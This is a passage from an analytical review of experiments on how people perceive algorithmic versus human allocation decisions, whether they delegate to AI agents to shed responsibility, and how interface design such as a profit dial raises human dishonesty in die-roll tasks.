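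The algorithm produced such unprincipled splits 12% of the time, compared with 5% for humans, because it made a separate random draw for each color of token, using the survey answers as the probabilities. When one player had 100 effort tokens and the other had none, for example, it had a 76% chance of leaving them alone and a 22% chance of splitting them equally.

That causes trouble if, for example, half of those surveyed are libertarians who would share nothing and the other half are egalitarians who would share everything. Each person is consistent, but an algorithm that gives each color a 50% chance of being shared is equally likely to produce any of eight combinations. Only two of these, sharing nothing and sharing everything, match what anyone surveyed wanted. Nobody surveyed would therefore defend the other three-quarters of its decisions, and half of all its decisions would fit none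 of the four principles in the table. Any agent that combines people's values one issue at a time could also make decisions that nobody would defend.

Chugunova and Luhan's estimates don't support their conclusion that an algorithm with consistent principles would have outperformed the humans. The algorithm's share of unprincipled splits was 7 percentage points higher, and each such split lowered satisfaction by 0.76 points, so the difference reduced the algorithm's average by only about 0.05 points. After adjusting for unprincipled splits, satisfaction was still 0.17 to 0.25 points higher with a human. Making the algorithm consistent would remove its most resented decisions, but people would probably still be a little happier with a human.

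### A human who can change the rule

A laboratory experiment with 90 students in January 2020 found the opposite preference. Sixty of them worked in teams of two. Each had eight minutes to move on-screen sliders to their exact midpoints and earned 10 cents for every slider positioned correctly. The computer then doubled the earnings of one team member, chosen at random, and pooled the team's money. For example, if one worker positioned 20 sliders and the other 5, and the computer doubled the first worker's earnings, the pool was €4.50.

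The remaining 30 students were deciders. Before the work began, each picked one of six rules for dividing the pools, such as equal shares, reward by merit or winner takes all, and the computer drew one of their picks. Workers knew how the computer had selected the rule but not what it was. They could then choose an algorithm that would apply it without exception, or a human decider who could switch to another of the six rules after seeing the team's results. Stating a preference cost 10 cents, but workers could express no preference for free.

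Of the workers, 55% paid for the human, 18% paid for the algorithm and 27% paid for neither. The only change in a follow-up with 58 other workers was that the human decider would lose a €10 fee for switching rules, which gave them a strong reason to follow the rule. Only 14% paid for this human and 19% for the algorithm, while 67% kept their 10 cents.

This doesn't fit well with Bigman and Gray's explanation, because a human who has to follow a rule can still think and feel. The workers seem to have valued a human's ability to set the rule aside when it didn't suit the case. They may have overestimated how often that would happen. Only 4 of the 20 deciders who could switch freely did so, and all four went back to the rule they had originally picked. The samples were small and came from a technical university, and a decision about money is much less serious than one about a missile strike.

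### What could reconcile the two experiments

Both experiments let the affected people choose, so who made the choice can't explain why most preferred the algorithm in one and the human in the other. The human decision-makers were also similar, since both were anonymous participants who were paid a flat fee and could decide freely. The algorithms differed much more. Chugunova and Luhan described theirs as drawing on several hundred people's judgments about the same tasks that participants had done. The algorithm in the slider experiment applied a rule that one stranger had picked before anyone had earned anything.

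The slider experiment also gave the human an advantage. The decider started with the same rule as the algorithm and could keep it or change it. A worker who trusted the decider not to make things worse had no reason to choose the algorithm. In Chugunova and Luhan's experiment, the algorithm could offer the views of many people instead of one. The human knew nothing about the pair that the algorithm didn't take into account, except sometimes their taste in paintings.

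This seems the most likely explanation, but it remains a conjecture until someone describes the same algorithm in both ways to different participants. It suggests that a manager who says only that "an AI will split the bonus" can't predict how colleagues will react. They may welcome a system that applies standards drawn from the whole staff and considers each person's contribution, but reject one that applies a formula they have never seen.

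The answer options also affect how the percentages compare. Chugunova and Luhan made everyone choose, while the slider experiment let people express no preference. Suppose half of Chugunova and Luhan's participants had been indifferent and had split evenly between the two deciders. Then out of every 100 participants, about 39 would have preferred the algorithm, 11 would have preferred the human, and 50 would have accepted either without complaint. To estimate resistance, a principal needs to know how many people strongly object, which a forced choice doesn't reveal.

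In both experiments, people may have chosen a human because they hoped for favorable treatment. In Chugunova and Luhan's experiment, those who were ahead through effort or talent leaned toward the human. In the slider experiment, workers who ended up with the freely deciding human completed 19 sliders on average, compared with 28 for those who ended up with the algorithm. High earners may have hoped for recognition and low earners for mercy. But the slider result could also mean that people worked less hard because they expected a lenient decider. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and the difference would matter a good deal to an employer.

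### Household chores, promotions and vaccines

Outside the laboratory games, a person can consistently think that AI would decide more fairly than a human and still prefer a human to decide, so survey results can seem to reverse with the wording of the question. In a survey by Helberger and colleagues, reviewed by Starke and colleagues, 54% of respondents thought that AI would make fairer decisions than a human, and 33% thought that a human would. In a European survey, 64% agreed that although algorithms might be objective, they felt uneasy about computers making decisions about them and preferred humans.

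Starke and colleagues found 14 studies that compared the perceived fairness of human and algorithmic decisions. In some, people considered algorithms fairer, while in others they considered humans fairer, mainly because they thought algorithms ignored context and anything that can't be expressed in numbers.

Lee and Baykal's 2017 laboratory study, one of the 14, shows why this might matter when people divide things among themselves. Groups divided rent, household chores, snacks or the credit for a game, and participants considered a division their group had discussed fairer than an algorithm's. Most wanted rewards to match contributions, but some preferred equal shares and spoke of self-sacrifice. In a discussion, someone can offer to do more of the cleaning because a housemate has exams, and the offer itself may be part of what makes the result feel fair. An algorithm that divides chores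 according to preferences stated in advance doesn't allow for such offers. The human alternative in this study was the group itself, whose members knew one another's circumstances, unlike a stranger looking at a table of tokens.

Decisions about staff raise the same concern. Newman, Fast and Harmon found in 2020 that people thought algorithmic decisions on promotion and performance reduced a person to a few measurements. Adding human oversight made the decisions seem fairer, but still less fair than those a human had made alone. Hüholt and Szech report that in a 2024 study of an imagined layoff by Freisinger and Schneider, the people affected also favored a human when the person in charge was deciding on their own behalf. A manager who signs off on an agent's bonus split will therefore probably meet less resistance than one who leaves the split to the agent, but more than one who decides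 it personally.

Workers may prefer a machine to hand out routine assignments. Chugunova and Luhan cite a field experiment by Bai and colleagues in a warehouse of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where either a computer terminal or a manager gave workers lists of items to collect. Workers who got their lists from the terminal considered the process fairer and picked items almost 20% more efficiently. This fits another study in Starke and colleagues' review, in which Nagtegaal found that people saw algorithms as fairer for simple decisions and humans as fairer for complex ones. A decision about a bonus would probably seem complex, at least to a colleague with a sick parent.

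According to Starke and colleagues, Lee and colleagues found in 2019 that explaining an algorithm's allocation made it seem fairer when the explanation helped people see that everyone had benefited equally, and less fair when it helped them see that the division was uneven. Letting people adjust the allocation also made it seem fairer. For the two colleagues, a chance to negotiate changes to the agent's proposal might therefore make the split seem fairer than a detailed explanation of how the agent arrived at $700 and $300 would.

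Acceptance is harder to win when a machine allocates scarce public resources, because some people have to wait or go without. *Using automated decision-making (ADM) to allocate Covid-19 vaccinations?* (Lünich and Kieslich, 2021) describes two early cases. At Stanford's medical center in December 2020, an algorithm gave few of the first doses to frontline doctors. It used employees' ages but not their contact with Covid patients, and the doctors protested. In Bavaria, software ranked people for vaccination appointments by age. It assigned a random age between 80 and 100 to younger people who qualified on other grounds, such as medical staff. People who were exactly 80 kept their true age, so they ranked below about 95% of this younger group, and few 80-year-olds got appointments.

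Both systems failed at what their operators wanted them to do. Lünich and Kieslich studied what happens when a system works as intended but people dislike its priorities. They surveyed 1,602 people in Germany in spring 2021, when vaccines were still rationed. On average, respondents were undecided about whether automated decisions were a workable way to distribute the doses (2.88 on a five-point scale). They also rated how they would feel about early vaccination for teachers (4.31 out of 5) and prisoners (2.09). Each then read that either a computer system or Germany's standing commission on vaccination had put one of these groups first.

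Putting prisoners first lowered the decision's perceived legitimacy by 0.66 points, and this effect didn't depend on whether the commission or the computer had decided. Trust in the decider didn't reduce it either. The respondents were partly onlookers and partly affected, since many were waiting for a dose themselves, and they seem to have cared a great deal about who came first. This survey doesn't support a principal's hope that a machine's reputation for objectivity will make an unpopular allocation acceptable. But in a 2018 study of criminal justice, reviewed by Starke and colleagues, Wang found that people were more willing to accept discriminatory outcomes when an algorithm had produced them.

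Most of these studies measure approval on a rating scale, which doesn't show whether better results could overcome an objection. In *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, Chan and Kurtis (2026) designed an experiment with about 1,500 US adults to find out. The experiment covers AI judges and autonomous weapons, either fully independent or under human oversight. Participants say how much better than the present system the AI would have to be before they would accept it, starting at 1% and rising to 100%. They answer separately for performance, equal treatment and cost. Those who refuse at every level of improvement on all three count as rejecting AI outright.

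Participants can also raise or lower a $100 donation to an organization that campaigns against AI in that field, but doing so reduces their own possible bonus. Chan and Kurtis registered the design in May 2026, without results. The same method could distinguish people who want a better machine from people who would refuse any machine when the decision is about allocating a bonus or ordering a vaccine queue. The bonus case would need a different standard, because equal treatment is one of the things in dispute.

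## Testing whether people delegate to shed responsibility

A manager who gives one colleague $700 and another $300 has to face the one who got $300, and may feel bad afterwards. The manager might avoid both by letting an AI agent choose the split. *Responsibility shifting* means delegating to feel less responsible for an outcome, or to be held less responsible by others. A manager who fears blame cares about what the colleagues know, while one who fears guilt would want to delegate even if nobody ever found out who had decided.

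Researchers studied this motive with human delegates long before they offered anyone an AI.

### Delegating to people

*Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments based on the dictator game. Over repeated rounds, principals either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. A principal who keeps hiring an agent who shares little gets a selfish result without personally deciding how much to share.

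Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested whether delegating a decision shifts the blame for it. They put students in groups of four, each with a dictator, a possible delegate and two receivers. Each group had 20 points to divide, worth about $2.40 apiece. A fair split gave everyone 5 points, and an unfair one gave the dictator and the delegate 9 each and the receivers 1 each. The dictator could choose either split or leave the choice to the delegate. In some sessions, one receiver could then spend a point to take up to seven points away from the others, and these deductions showed whom the receivers blamed.

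| Who chose the unfair split | Points taken from the dictator | Points taken from the delegate |
|---|---|---|
| The dictator | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The delegate, after the dictator delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 |

Delegating therefore spared the dictator about 69% of the punishment for an unfair split. Dictators made use of this, with 56% delegating when receivers could punish, compared with 17% when receivers couldn't. Each figure comes from only about 35 dictators, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

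Much of that increase may have been about money. Delegates chose the unfair split 40% of the time, so a dictator who delegated could expect

$$0.4 \times (9 - 1.31) + 0.6 \times (5 - 0.24) = 5.93$$

points, compared with 4.73 for choosing the unfair split directly and 4.80 for choosing the fair one. A dictator with no conscience at all would have delegated. The 17% who delegated when nobody could punish them are better evidence of guilt, because they gave up a certain 9 points for the chance that someone else would choose fairly.

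Bartling and Fischbacher also let some dictators leave the choice to a computerized die with a 40% chance of picking the unfair split. When the die picked it, receivers took 2.98 points from the dictator, compared with 4.64 from dictators in the same sessions who chose it themselves. Using the die therefore reduced the dictator's punishment by about 36%, roughly half the reduction from delegating to a person. Delegating to an AI agent should spare a manager much of the blame if people regard the agent as a kind of person, and less if they regard it as a complicated die.

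Delegating seems to shift blame even when the delegate has little power. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl and Grossman, 2013) reports that dictators escaped some punishment even when their intermediary could choose only between two unfair outcomes. Receivers punished the intermediary more for making that choice, but not for starting a random draw between the two outcomes.

In all these games the dictator stood to gain from unfairness, unlike a manager splitting someone else's bonus. *With great power, comes great responsibility, so why do so many leaders* (Steffel, 2016) describes experiments closer to the manager's position, which Steffel ran with Elanor Williams and Jaclyn Perrmann-Graham. People were two or three times as likely to delegate an unappealing choice when choosing for others as when choosing for themselves. In one experiment, participants imagined booking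 a hotel for a business trip and could leave the choice to an office manager. According to Northeastern University's *New research explores why people ‘pass the buck’*, they delegated more often when the room was for their boss, especially if all the hotels had two stars rather than five.

Another version tested blame separately from guilt. Participants delegated more often if the boss would know who had made the booking, so they cared about blame. But they delegated more for a boss who would never find out than for themselves, so blame wasn't the only reason.

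Steffel and colleagues also varied who the delegate was. When the options were unappealing, people would delegate even to a coworker with no relevant expertise, as long as that person could take responsibility. People delegated less if they would remain officially responsible, and they avoided delegating to people of lower status. They were less interested in putting the decision off or flipping a coin, which would have left the responsibility with them.

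These results give little reason to expect people to shift responsibility to an AI agent. An agent has no rank in the office, and nobody can discipline it. The manager who used it normally stays accountable for the result, though people could still use the agent as an excuse.

### What to look for when the delegate is an AI

The economists Dana, Weber and Kuang introduced the term *moral wiggle room* in 2007 for ambiguity that lets people act selfishly, or avoid a hard choice, and still think well of themselves. In one of their experiments, described in Kirchkamp and Strobel's *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (2018), two dictators decided at the same time, and the selfish outcome took effect only if both chose it. Each could therefore guarantee a fair outcome, just as a single dictator could. Yet 65% chose the selfish option, compared with 26% of those who decided alone. Each could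 reason that the outcome also depended on the other dictator.

An AI delegate could create a different kind of ambiguity. Few people know how well an AI makes moral choices, so someone who wants to avoid such a choice can decide that the AI is probably good at making them. Vague instructions may create similar ambiguity, as in the cheating experiments in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

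If people delegate to shed responsibility, they should do it more when the consequences are real, since a hypothetical choice leaves nobody responsible for anything. They should also do it more when the choice is hard, and when the delegate can take the blame. Other motives would produce some of the same behavior:

| People delegate because they want to | Real consequences | A harder choice | Staying officially responsible |
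|---|---|---|---|
| shed responsibility | more delegation | more delegation | less delegation |
| get a better decision | more delegation | more delegation | no change |
| save effort | less delegation | more delegation | no change |

People who believe that an AI chooses better have more reason to use it when the choice matters, and so do people who want an excuse. Researchers therefore can't tell the two apart by making the stakes real or the decision harder. They could do so by changing who is officially responsible, or by using a task in which the AI can't decide better than the person.

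### Two charities and a button

Hüholt and Szech's experiments with 5,639 participants tested how real stakes and difficulty affect delegation, and found that people delegated more to AI than to other people. Participants chose which of two donations the experimenters would make in their name. One was $5 to the Against Malaria Foundation, enough for a mosquito net for one child. The other was $7 to Helen Keller International, enough to provide vitamin A to seven children. Participants read that the charity evaluator GiveWell ranked both programs among the best. If they did nothing for 20 seconds, the malaria donation went ahead. The experimenters carried out one decision in ten, and the choice didn't affect participants' own pay.

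People disagreed about which donation to make. Among those who chose for themselves, 56% of the students in the first study picked the vitamins. In the second study, which used nationally representative samples, 59% of Germans and 65% of Americans picked the net.

Before the 20 seconds began, participants could delegate their choice of donation. Some could delegate only to an AI, and they learned nothing more about it. The others could delegate only to another participant, whose own choice would then count for both of them. Participants who delegated never found out which donation was made for them.

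| Sample | Delegated to AI | Delegated to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly students in Karlsruhe | 17.0% | 6.75% |
| Germany and US, all participants | 27.8% | 18.3% |
| Germany and US, real donation | 29.7% | 15.9% |
| Germany and US, hypothetical donation | 25.9% | 20.7% |
| US follow-up, real donation | 18.6% | 11.0% |

The follow-up, with 592 people, ruled out the possibility that participants avoided a human delegate because they didn't want to burden a stranger. When participants read that the stranger had already chosen and wouldn't have to do anything, 11.6% delegated, about the same as before.

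A large majority of people made the decision themselves in every version, and delegation to AI ranged from 17% to 30% among people doing much the same task. Predictions of behavior based on these results should start from both findings.

When the donation was real rather than hypothetical, delegation to AI rose from 25.9% to 29.7%, while delegation to people fell from 20.7% to 15.9%. Delegation to AI was therefore about 13% lower when the donation was hypothetical. Hüholt and Szech describe it as 40% less likely, but that figure compares the change for AI with the change for people.

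The real and hypothetical versions differed in more than their stakes. With a real donation, people who kept the decision then had to make the timed choice, and delegating meant pressing a special button instead of "Next". With a hypothetical donation, people picked one of two answers and never had to choose a charity. Either difference could have changed how often people delegated to both the AI and the human, so the change in either rate is not good evidence by itself. The growth in the gap between the two rates, from 5 points to 14, is better evidence because these differences should have affected both rates in roughly the same way.

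That larger gap suggests that real consequences make an AI more attractive relative to a person. The gap doesn't fit the simplest version of responsibility shifting, which predicts more delegation to both AIs and people. Hüholt and Szech hadn't expected delegation to people to fall. They suggest that when the alternative is another person, people feel they ought to decide themselves, whereas an AI seems like a different way of deciding. That's plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

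As predicted, people who found the choice difficult were more likely to delegate it. In the first study, 9.8% of those who found the choice very easy delegated it, compared with 23.7% of those who found it very difficult. In the second, the rates were 16.8% and 41.0%. In *Delegating Decisions*, Steffel and Williams found the same with human delegates in eight experiments. People delegated difficult decisions, important or not, because they expected to regret choosing wrongly.

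Hüholt and Szech's participants rated the difficulty of the choice after deciding, so some may have called it hard because they had avoided it. If people do delegate hard choices more often, an agent will receive more of the hard cases than its overall delegation rate suggests, which affects how much its values matter. But difficulty had similar effects with both delegates, so it can't explain why more people chose the AI.

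Another of Hüholt and Szech's predictions failed. Half of the students had to decide which of two donation vouchers the experimenters would destroy, instead of which donation they would make. Steffel's results suggest that this more unpleasant choice should have increased delegation. Delegation to a person rose from 4.5% to 9.0%, which wasn't quite statistically significant, and delegation to AI went from 17.7% to 16.2%.

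### Feeling less responsible

Participants in the second study also rated how much responsibility they wanted and felt, and how much of a moral obligation they had to decide. When the delegate was a person, people who delegated scored about 0.76 points lower on a five-point scale than those who didn't. The gap was 0.24 points wider when the delegate was an AI. Hüholt and Szech take this as a sign that an AI relieves people of more responsibility than a human delegate does.

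Their regression allows a closer look:

| | AI on offer | Person on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the decision | 4.13 | 3.97 |
| Delegated | 3.13 | 3.21 |

People who delegated to an AI felt about as responsible as people who delegated to a person. The gap in felt responsibility between those who kept the decision and those who delegated it was larger when the alternative was an AI, but two-thirds of that increase came from those who kept the decision, who felt more responsible if they had turned down an AI than if they had turned down a person. Hüholt and Szech also acknowledge that the people who delegate may simply be those who want little responsibility.

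The evidence on beliefs is stronger because it doesn't depend on who chose to delegate. Everyone in the second study, including those who could delegate only to a person, rated whether an AI could make good moral decisions and good choices between donations. People offered an AI gave an average rating of 2.63 out of 5 when the donation was hypothetical and 2.81 when it was real. People offered a human delegate gave an average of 2.47 in both cases. The experimenters assigned the versions at random, so the groups should have started with the same opinions. Having an AI available for a real decision seems to have improved people's opinion of it, as one would expect if they were looking for a justification.

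Real stakes raised the average rating by only 0.18 points, or 0.17 standard deviations, and it stayed below the midpoint of the scale. The difference between people who delegated to the AI (about 3.50) and those who were offered it but kept the decision (about 2.42) was six times as large. Participants gave these ratings after deciding, so the small increase could have helped them to delegate or made them feel better afterward.

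### A better decision or a better excuse

Perhaps people delegate to an AI because they think it will choose well. Hüholt and Szech asked the students in the first study to explain their decision in their own words. Of those who delegated to the AI, 44% said it would make a better decision and 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Of those who delegated to a person, 4% gave the first reason and 44% gave the second.

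These percentages make it look as if an AI attracts fewer people who want to shed responsibility. Turning them back into numbers of people gives a different picture. Each delegate was on offer to 400 students, and some gave more than one reason:

| Reason | Delegated to AI | Delegated to a person |
|---|---|---|
| The delegate would decide better | 30 | 1 |
| The choice was hard, or they had no clear preference | 22 | 14 |
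| They had too little information | 7 | 5 |
| They wanted to hand over responsibility | 13 | 12 |
| All who delegated | 68 | 27 |

Almost the same number of students said they wanted to hand over responsibility to the AI as to the person. But 41 more students delegated to the AI than to the person, including 29 more who expected a better decision. Taken at face value, these answers suggest that people are about as likely to shift responsibility to an AI as to a person, and that confidence in the AI explains most of the difference.

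The reasons participants gave may not be their real ones. Saying that the AI would decide better is more flattering than admitting to not wanting responsibility, and it's more believable about an AI than about a randomly chosen student. When participants in the second study picked their reasons from a list, they more often admitted to handing over responsibility if the decision had been hypothetical, which fits with people being reluctant to admit it when the decision is real. Hüholt and Szech also point out that participants knew nothing about this AI that could justify their confidence. It was a neural network trained on the choices of participants who had decided for themselves.

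But it is risky to treat the answer "better decision" as a sign of self-deception, because if the theory is supported both when people mention responsibility and when they don't, no answer could count against it. Confidence in the AI was also more reasonable here than it would be for many moral choices, because the problem was partly factual. Someone who knew more about malaria, vitamin deficiency and the cost of saving a life would be better placed to choose, and several students gave cost per life saved as their reason for picking a charity. A manager splitting a bonus can't defer to an AI's knowledge in the same way, because the manager already has the facts about revenue and hours.

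Trust in the AI and a wish to escape responsibility probably both contributed, and the same person can have both motives. Telling participants that their names would stay attached to the AI's choices would help to separate the two. People who delegated to escape responsibility would then have a reason to decide for themselves, while people who trusted the AI would not. Steffel and colleagues made this comparison with human delegates. Hüholt and Szech suggest that future studies trace outcomes back to the person who delegated, but to counteract responsibility shifting rather than to separate the motives.

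### ChatGPT as a go-between

In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman used a task in which trust in an AI's judgment matters much less. Participants played a dictator game with $10 and could involve ChatGPT in the decision. ChatGPT would then make the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. Involving ChatGPT made the experiment much longer, but about 35% of participants chose to do it.

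People who involved ChatGPT gave the recipient significantly less. This would make sense if they wanted to keep more money and feel less bad about it, but they would have no obvious reason to give less if they only wanted to find a fair amount.

Participants chose whether to involve ChatGPT. Tontrup and Sprigman found that *prosocial* participants, who give weight to other people's payoffs, were significantly more likely to do so than *proself* ones, who mainly consider their own. If ChatGPT had no effect on giving, this difference would lead those who involve it to give more on average than those who don't, as an invented example shows. Suppose that there are 50 prosocial people, who give $4 each when they decide alone, and 50 proself people, who give $1. If 25 prosocial and 10 proself people involve ChatGPT, and it has no effect on them, they should give $3.14 on average, while the other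 65 people should give $2.15. If those who involve ChatGPT instead give less than the others, it must have lowered their average giving by more than 99 cents.

The direction also makes sense if people are shedding responsibility. Proself participants can keep most of the money without feeling very guilty, so they have little use for an excuse. Prosocial participants would feel worse, so an excuse would help them more. Still, the comparison could be misleading if the prosocial participants who involved ChatGPT were unusually tempted to keep the money.

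People may also give less simply because a go-between puts distance between them and the recipient. To control for this, Tontrup and Sprigman repeated the procedure with a *non-agentive* program, one that doesn't appear to act or decide for itself, in place of ChatGPT. The program created as much distance as ChatGPT and had no more influence over the amount, so the comparison isolates the effect of seeing the go-between as something that can take responsibility. Participants who attributed more responsibility for the transfer to ChatGPT were also more likely to involve it.

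This is the best evidence here that people use an AI to reduce the moral burden of a selfish choice. It is weaker evidence of how many people do so, because some of the 35% may have been curious about ChatGPT or wanted to talk the decision through. Carrying out a transfer is also a much smaller role than choosing the amount. A manager with nothing to gain from the split has no selfish choice to excuse, so the donation experiments are a closer match for that manager.

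### How much responsibility a machine takes on

Kirchkamp and Strobel's experiment, with 399 participants in Jena in 2016, appears to count against the idea that people delegate to shed responsibility. A dictator who decided alone could take €12 and leave the recipient €2, or split the money so that each got €10. Two other versions had two dictators, who each received €12 if both chose the unequal split; otherwise all three players received €10. In one of these versions the second dictator made their own choice, and in the other a computer made it for them. The computer chose the unequal split as often as human dictators had in earlier sessions, and participants knew this.

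Before learning the outcome, dictators rated their responsibility for it from 0 to 100. Kirchkamp and Strobel had expected people to feel more responsible when they shared the decision with a computer than with a human partner, since a computer has no free will and can't feel guilt. Ratings were 2.4 points lower with a computer, but the difference wasn't significant, with a margin of error of about 6.5 points either way. Feelings of guilt and the share of selfish choices didn't differ significantly either.

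Hüholt and Szech cite this experiment as a case where a machine made no difference, and it weakens the idea that an AI relieves people of more responsibility than a person can. But people felt 14 points less responsible when they shared the decision with another human than when they decided alone. If a computer partner had about the same effect, people felt roughly 16 points less responsible with it too. The experiment therefore supports the view that people can share responsibility with a machine.

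The experiment also left participants little moral wiggle room. They knew exactly how the computer would choose, so they couldn't persuade themselves that it had better judgment, and they didn't choose to involve it. A manager who brings in an opaque AI agent has a more convenient excuse, but may also bear more responsibility for the outcome. Guilt seems harder to share than responsibility, since dictators with a human partner felt only 5 points less guilty than those who decided alone, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

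Blame from others is a separate question. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, had 149 people in Germany solve ten logic puzzles. Each then chose whether another participant's pay would depend on their own answers or on a delegate's. The delegate was a person for some and an algorithm for others, and the algorithm made as many mistakes as the people in the room. The affected participants could raise or lower the decider's pay by up to €4, depending on whether the decider had delegated and whether the answer was right. On average they gave a reward in every case:

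| Average reward | Used own answers | Delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm on offer, right answer | €2.38 | €2.70 |
| Algorithm on offer, wrong answer | €0.85 | €1.30 |
| Person on offer, right answer | €2.03 | €2.09 |
| Person on offer, wrong answer | €0.73 | €0.83 |

After a wrong answer, people who had delegated to the algorithm received 44 cents more than people who had relied on themselves, a statistically significant difference. When the delegate was a person, the difference was 10 cents and not significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that delegating to a machine makes it easier to avoid punishment than delegating to a person.

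Their data only weakly support that comparison, because a significant difference and an insignificant one may not differ significantly from each other. Their reported p-values imply that the algorithm's advantage over the person was about 35 cents, with a margin of error of about 53 cents, so it could easily be zero. The result contrasts with Bartling and Fischbacher's, where delegating to a person removed most of the punishment. There was less blame to pass on here, because a delegate who gets a puzzle wrong has only made a mistake, whereas Bartling and Fischbacher's delegates chose to be unfair.

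Whether or not machines attract less blame, Feier and colleagues' participants didn't delegate to an algorithm significantly more often than to a person. Of those who could use the algorithm, 56% did, compared with 46% of those who could use a human delegate. People mainly delegated when they thought they had solved the puzzles badly themselves. But each participant chose only once, without seeing how others had fared. When Bartling and Fischbacher repeated their game over ten rounds, delegation rose from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second, apparently because dictators learned that delegating benefited them. Managers might likewise learn to delegate to an AI agent after seeing someone else escape blame by pointing to one.

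## Checking how the form of instruction changes what people ask for

Suppose the manager wants $700 of the bonus to go to a friend on the team. If the software takes exact amounts, the manager has to type $700 next to the friend's name. An AI agent would accept "reward whoever matters most to the team", which might produce the same split without the manager having asked for it. If people value not having to ask, they should delegate more often when they can give vague instructions. But vague instructions might also make people greedier once they delegate, without making more of them delegate. A forecaster has to know which happens, because the first effect would give agents more decisions to make, while the second would make their decisions worse.

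### Rules, examples and a dial

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared several forms of instruction in a task where people could cheat for money. Participants in the US watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

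In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had to let a simple program do it. Some gave the program explicit rules by entering the number it should report for each of the six possible rolls. Others trained it by picking one of three sets of example reports, which were honest, somewhat inflated, or all sixes. The rest set a seven-notch dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

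In the second study, with 801 people, those in the three delegation groups could now choose to report the rolls themselves, and they saw how their form of instruction worked before choosing.

| | Honest (both studies) | Chose to delegate (second study) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% | – |
| Explicit rules | about 75% | 53% |
| Choice of training data | about 50% | 51% |
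| Dial | about 15% | 50% |

### Vagueness didn't attract more people

About half of people delegated whichever interface they used. Köbis and colleagues had predicted that more would delegate with the training data and the dial, which let them profit from cheating without explicitly telling the AI to cheat. The delegation rate was 4 percentage points lower with the dial than with the rules. The margin of error was about 10 points, so the dial could plausibly have raised delegation by 6 points at most, whereas it lowered honesty by 60 points.

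The people who chose to delegate also cheated about as often as those in the first study who had no choice. If the dial had mainly attracted people looking for a way to cheat, those who chose to delegate should have cheated more often. In *Tempted to cheat*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview about the research, Rahwan says the team had expected people to delegate willingly so they could profit without bearing the full moral burden.

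This is evidence against the idea that people seek out a delegate so they can stay vague. They may still use the moral wiggle room once they have it. The paired dictators in Dana, Weber and Kuang's experiment did so, although they had not chosen to share the decision.

The result is less informative about larger stakes. Nobody could gain more than 25 cents by cheating, and the roughly even split under every interface could also have occurred because people hardly cared how they reported the rolls. Someone with thousands of dollars to gain might look harder for a convenient agent. But at these stakes, there is no reason to forecast a higher delegation rate just because an agent accepts vague goals.

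Being able to refuse still greatly reduced total cheating. If the people who kept the task were as honest as those who never had the option to delegate, about 45% of everyone offered the dial cheated, compared with about 85% when everyone had to use it. With explicit rules, the same calculation gives about 16% instead of 25%.

### Why the dial led to so much cheating

Köbis and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to cheat when they don't have to tell the machine how. That fits the order of the results, but it can't explain why honesty fell from 95% to 75% with explicit rules, which they hadn't expected. Someone who tells a program to report every 2 as a 6 has told it exactly how to cheat. Honesty may have fallen because setting a rule takes a single dishonest decision, while a person reporting the rolls has to lie again each time.

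The 15% figure for the dial also depends on a strict definition of honesty. Anyone who moved the dial even one notch away from "maximize accuracy" counted as cheating, although that notch was worth only about 4 cents. The 85% who cheated therefore include people who wanted a few cents as well as people who wanted as much as they could get. A person who set the dial at random would have counted as honest one time in seven, or 14%. Köbis and colleagues' main findings held when they checked them against the totals people asked the program to report, so the effect isn't just a product of the definition.

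Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues (2025) tested the explanation more directly in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, with 788 people who all had to use the dial. Half could preview what the program would report at each setting. If people cheat because they don't know what the program will do, the preview should have made them more honest. It had no significant effect. The average setting was 4.28 with the preview and 4.09 without it, on a scale from 1 (fully accurate) to 7. People did use the preview, since those who had it tried more settings and predicted their payoffs more accurately.

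Engelmann and colleagues also changed the labels. For half of the participants, the dial ran from "maximize honesty" to "maximize cheating" instead of from accuracy to profit:

| | Accuracy to profit | Honesty to cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Average setting (1 to 7) | 4.80 | 3.56 |
| Chose full honesty | 11% | 30% |
| Chose the maximum | 31% | 20% |
| Average bonus | £0.51 | £0.46 |

The wording mattered much more than the information. This may be partly because "maximize profit" sounds like a legitimate goal in a paid experiment. People who saw that label thought it was more permissible to choose a high setting, and they felt more honest afterward. Some of the people Köbis and colleagues counted as cheaters may not have thought they were cheating.

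But even when the dial's label used the word "cheating", 70% of people asked for at least some of it. Only 5% misreported their own rolls and 25% wrote dishonest rules, although the samples differed. Neither a flattering label nor ignorance of what the program would do can fully explain this gap. People may infer from the dial that the experimenters consider every setting acceptable, and those who would be ashamed to choose the maximum can choose a middle setting instead. If so, a company that adds a "maximize my share" slider to a bargaining agent could make its users greedier, even if it explains exactly what each setting does.

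### Instructions in ordinary words

Most people who use an AI agent type what they want. In another study by Köbis and colleagues, 390 people reported die rolls themselves and also wrote instructions for a human agent and for a chatbot, knowing that one of the three would determine their pay. According to the participants, about 25% of their instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same as with explicit rules and far less than with the dial. Independent readers put the figure at 40%, mostly because they saw more requests for partial cheating.

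Most people's written instructions were less vague than a dial setting, though ordinary language would have let them be just as vague. They also didn't clearly ask for more cheating from the chatbot than from the human. Each person wrote instructions for both, so a wish to appear consistent could have hidden a difference.

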